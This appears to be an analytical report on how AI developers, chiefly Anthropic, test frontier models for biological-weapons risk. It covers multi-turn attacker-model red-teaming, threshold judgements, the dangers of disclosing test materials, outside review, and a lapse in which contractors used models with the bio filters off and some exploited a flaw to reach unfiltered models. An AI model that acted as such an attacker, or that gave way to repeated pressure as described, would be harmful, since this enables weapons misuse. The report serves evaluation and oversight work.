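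The plan for twice-yearly trials works only if a developer can still act on the results after releasing a model. A company that hosts its own model can tighten the safeguards if a later trial shows that the model gives more help than expected, and METR thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But a company can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a trial that finishes after release is too late for those models.

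## What developers publish and what they withhold

Outsiders learn about developers' pre-release tests mainly from system cards. In its cards, Anthropic describes automated adversarial conversations and the tests it uses to make release decisions as separate exercises, run partly on different versions of the model.

### Anthropic's multi-turn tests

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic describes how it builds a multi-turn test. Policy experts write a specification for a simulated user, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user as the attacker model. Anthropic then grades each conversation against a rubric for the area of risk being tested. It publishes the appropriate response rate, which is the share of conversations in which the target behaved appropriately throughout. This is roughly 100% minus the attack success rate per conversation. Anthropic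 warns against comparing scores between areas because each has its own rubric.

For biological weapons, Anthropic presents the rates in a chart with a written description. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives a model), Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on biological weapons, surveillance and violent extremism, although its multi-turn results were comparable overall. The system prompt on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, improved the biology result. Anthropic says the production safeguards also helped offset the decline, but it gives no figure for this.

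The card gives exact figures for child safety, whereas for biology readers have to estimate them from the chart. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 84% (±6 points) of multi-turn child safety conversations, compared with 89% (±5 points) for Mythos 5. On claude.ai, where it has a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 100%. From these figures, readers can tell that the gap between the two models may be due to chance and that the system prompt made a real difference.

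Anthropic also leaves out some details of the biology test's design. It reports that its new test of influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, but gives no such count for biology. It names the attacker model, Opus 4.6, but not the judge. It also doesn't say whether the attacker still had its refusal training, which could have interfered with its role. For its automated cybersecurity tests, Anthropic does say it used an attacker without refusal training.

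Opus 4.6 is also much less capable than Mythos 5.1, and Panfilov and colleagues' results suggest that this gap would tend to make Mythos 5.1 look safer. The gap can't explain why Mythos 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on biology. Unless that decline was due to chance, a stronger attacker might have found a larger decline.

Anthropic's policy experts also read the transcripts. They found that across several areas of risk, Mythos 5.1 still declined the most dangerous steps, but it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, or agreed to something it had already declined. Single-question tests could not have revealed the second problem.

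Anthropic keeps revising the tests, so readers can't easily follow a trend from one card to the next. It updated the surveillance conversations for the Sonnet 5 card and introduced new election conversations in the Opus 5 card. These revisions can change older models' scores, so comparing models within one card is safer than comparing figures from two.

The summaries of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in Anthropic's online Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) include no multi-turn result for biology, though both refer readers to the full cards. The hub does include one for elections, reporting that Haiku 5.5 behaved appropriately in 99% of multi-turn conversations, up from 93% for Haiku 4.5. The full card for Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported an improvement on biological weapons.

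The Fable 5.1 card also has a long section on how well the finished product's cybersecurity safeguards resisted attack, but no equivalent section for biology. In one cybersecurity test, an attacker model could send up to 400 messages per task, and a program then checked whether it had achieved its goal. No program can check whether a biological plan would work, but evaluators could still count how often the safeguards let through a rule-breaking answer. OpenAI's multi-turn tests of GPT-6 Astra leave a similar gap because they ran without the production filters.

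### What release decisions depend on

Anthropic decides how to release a model by assessing whether it has crossed either of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

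The evaluations Anthropic lists for these decisions include expert red-teaming, a group exercise and several automated tasks, but not the automated multi-turn test. For much of the listed work, Anthropic used an early version of Mythos 5.1 that had no refusal training but still occasionally refused.

In the CB-1 evaluations, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts averaged 0.221.

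The human ratings were more mixed. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median usefulness rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert. Of three chemistry experts, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0. Reviewers also found numerical errors of a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward.

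In the group exercise, biologists with doctorates worked with AI experts for 16 hours on protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams included plant-disease specialists. Those two teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without such specialists outscored one of them on every measure.

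Anthropic ran similar exercises for Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 said so. The model apparently saved people a lot of time, but graders thought the resulting plans would probably not work, and no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

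### From pass marks to overall judgement

Pass marks on knowledge tests are mostly useful for ruling out danger, and Anthropic's leading models now exceed several of them. Anthropic therefore no longer tries to settle whether these models cross the CB-1 threshold, which it writes is difficult to say with full confidence. It treats them as if they do and applies the matching safeguards. It also plans to retire one automated test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the model's designs would work.

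Anthropic also doesn't use a single score to decide whether a model reaches CB-2. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short because the model produces few new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and tends to make mistakes that only experts would notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had called the same decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It believed then that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

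Some decisions depend on comparisons between models. Anthropic reasoned that Sonnet 5.5 can't have crossed the CB-2 threshold because Opus 5.5, which is more capable on most tests, had not. It used only automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5's biological abilities, since that model is not at the frontier. This saves scarce expert time, but if Anthropic misjudged Opus 5.5, it could misjudge the smaller models too.

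When the evidence conflicts, overall judgement is probably better than a pass mark, since it would be odd to let a score of 0.81 on one task outweigh a panel of experts. But relying on judgement makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a developer is applying a consistent standard. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2, but wants Anthropic to say what results would have changed its conclusion, much as McCaslin and colleagues recommend in their reporting standard.

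A developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on its updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's models might well have met the old threshold, since the company now says they may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but it says they do not meet the new one.

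The new wording may have made less difference in practice than this suggests. Anthropic put broader biology safeguards on Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 even though it judged that none of them had crossed CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that developers already make many decisions in this grey area, and proposes adding formal warning levels between the thresholds. These levels would at least let outsiders see which evidence leads to which safeguards.

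### Why full disclosure is dangerous

A scientist who doubts a published result would normally ask for the materials and repeat the experiment. For a biological red-teaming exercise, the materials could themselves help an attacker. *Biorisk-gym* identifies four sensitive products:

- **Scenarios** set out what an attacker is trying to do and what information the attacker needs, in an organised form that someone could reuse.
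- **Rubrics** describe a successful answer, so an attacker could use one as a checklist.
- **Transcripts** may contain dangerous answers, including material that nobody had written down before.
- **The attacker model** is built to get dangerous information out of other models, and it would do so for whoever controlled it.

Making the test more accurate can make its rubric more dangerous. Dalal and colleagues suggest recording trials in which experts help novices, finding out which information the successful novices needed, and building the rubric from that. Scores would then be tied to real performance, unlike those from current adversarial tests. But the rubric would also be a tested list of the information most useful to novices.

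They withheld their own code, test materials, transcripts and data, and gave private access only to Apart Research, which ran the hackathon. This was sensible, but the paper also doesn't clearly state which model was the judge or explain Claude Sonnet's zero scores, and these details would not help an attacker.

### Who should keep the materials

Developers currently keep most of these materials to themselves. This means the materials never have to leave the company, and its staff can test model versions that outsiders can't get. But the few available biosecurity experts are spread across several companies that duplicate each other's work. Dalal and colleagues also point out that developers have an incentive, perhaps an unconscious one, to design tests that their own models will pass. And a company that tests only its own models can't measure the combined risk from several companies' models.

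A government body could hold one library of scenarios and test every developer's models with it. Governments already have systems for classifying secrets and controlling access to them, and the experts could work together. But governments work slowly, none can yet evaluate every frontier release, and in most countries it is unclear whether the government could require developers to submit their models.

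A non-profit could be independent of the developers, move faster than a government, and publish methods and overall results while keeping the dangerous details private. But one breach or loss of trust would affect everyone who relied on it. It would also need steady funding, and foreign governments might not want to depend on it. Dalal and colleagues think a company that sold such tests would be worse than any of these options, because it would have commercial reasons to publicise its methods.

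They favour dividing the materials between institutions but do not work out the details. Under one possible split, a government would hold the scenarios and rubrics, and developers would hold the transcripts from their own models. This would keep developers from writing the tests for their own models, though an outsider would still need to check the scoring.

### The three reporting tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting biological safety evaluations sorts information into three tiers. It addresses the risks that a report will contain dangerous information or draw attention to a way of misusing AI. The last column of this table is not from the Forum and shows what someone at each tier could check.

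| Tier | Examples of what belongs in it | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question, general methods, models tested, main findings, limitations | Whether the conclusion follows from the reported results |
| Trusted networks | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results | Whether the scenarios and scoring are reasonable |
| Private | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private datasets | Whether individual answers were harmful, and whether a fix worked |

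Trusted networks include government agencies, other developers and trusted researchers. The private tier is for those responsible for managing the risk, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency. The Forum allows some information to move between tiers. For instance, a developer could disclose a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

The tiers do not fit automated conversations perfectly. Scenarios resemble the threat models in the middle tier, and transcripts that reveal a model's weakness belong in the private tier. The Forum has no category for an attacker model, which is a working tool rather than a dataset or method.

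How much to disclose can also depend on the result. The Forum suggests that if a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall level of risk. It also reports that some experts think a developer should disclose more than usual when it claims its model lacks a dangerous capability, because others need to be able to check the claim and the details should be less dangerous.

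Withholding figures when results are alarming is a reasonable way to limit harm, but it can distort the public record. Suppose ten developers run the same test, and the seven with reassuring results publish their figures while the three with alarming results publish a sentence each. Anyone who averages the published figures will underestimate the danger. Readers may also treat a missing figure as bad news, which would draw attention to the models that most need protection. Developers could avoid part of this problem by deciding what to publish before they see the results.

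### Can outsiders check a secret result?

One objection to this secrecy is that the public has to take the developer's word for the result. The usual reply is that vetted third parties can see the secret material and check it on the public's behalf.

There is good evidence that a vetted reviewer can see a developer's non-public material, disagree with the developer in public and still work with it afterwards. Anthropic gave METR non-public material so that METR could review part of Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, which argued that the risk of its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

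But the developer usually sets the terms of an outside assessment. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 before release, it worked unpaid, using Anthropic's API and some information the company supplied. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text, and readers can't see what Anthropic changed, if anything.

Both METR reviews were about AI research, not biology. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 is a closer example, because SecureBio's scientists talked to the model with the filters off and could judge its replies themselves. Readers still had to trust SecureBio's account of those replies, but they did not have to rely only on OpenAI's.

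Outsiders without special access can check much less. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes 10,552 runs of Fable 5.1 on the company's biology benchmarks. The model refused so often that it answered only seven of the 100 tasks in one benchmark. LatchBio could confirm that the safeguards were strict, but found it very hard to compare the model's capabilities with those of Opus 5. An ordinary customer would therefore struggle to check whether Anthropic was right about CB-2.

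Careful readers can still use public documents to check how recent a developer's tests are. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that, as far as its authors know, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from the Opus 4.8 card in May 2026. Anthropic had released several more capable models since then. Finding this required only a system card that listed the tests.

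Third-party checks therefore partly answer the objection. They work best when the reviewer can read the transcripts, choose some of the tests and publish without the developer's approval. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so by August 2026.

Much of what readers need isn't dangerous to publish. An evaluator can report the number of conversations, the turns in each, the number of attempts per goal, the names of the attacker and judge, and how often experts agreed with the judge, without revealing any of the transcripts. The Frontier Model Forum puts the method of analysis and the study's limitations in the public tier, with exceptions for hazardous details. Anthropic could have stated several of these facts about Mythos 5.1's multi-turn biology test, and the risk of helping a real attacker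 is a weak reason for leaving them out.

### Contractors with the filters off

Withholding the materials isn't enough if people can get the same dangerous answers directly from the model. Developers employ many contractors to talk to models and rate their answers, and some do red-teaming. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not been running on the platforms these contractors used.

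The Next Web reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside companies had vetted them, but many of those companies had no screening that could stop even the less skilled attackers CB-1 covers. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer.

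The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of which conversations the filters would have flagged. Evaluators often have good reason to turn off the blocking, but not the record, which would have let Anthropic notice suspicious conversations at the time.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the users had written during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

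The review is reassuring, but it has two weaknesses. First, it depended on an automated judge, Sonnet 5, and no human would have read a transcript that the judge failed to flag. Second, an attacker hired as a red-teamer would have left transcripts that looked like ordinary red-teaming, the category that staff checked least. If staff found nothing concerning in the 30 transcripts they checked out of 378, the whole group could still contain as many as about 34 concerning ones, at the 95% confidence level.

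The gap also led Anthropic to revise its published risk assessment. Its February risk report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low". It says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems remain undiscovered. The case for leaving test materials with developers assumes that they can control who uses their models, but for eleven months Anthropic did not know that this control had failed.

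A second failure on the same platforms involved a far more capable model. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models that were not part of their work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological filters blocking its answers. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.
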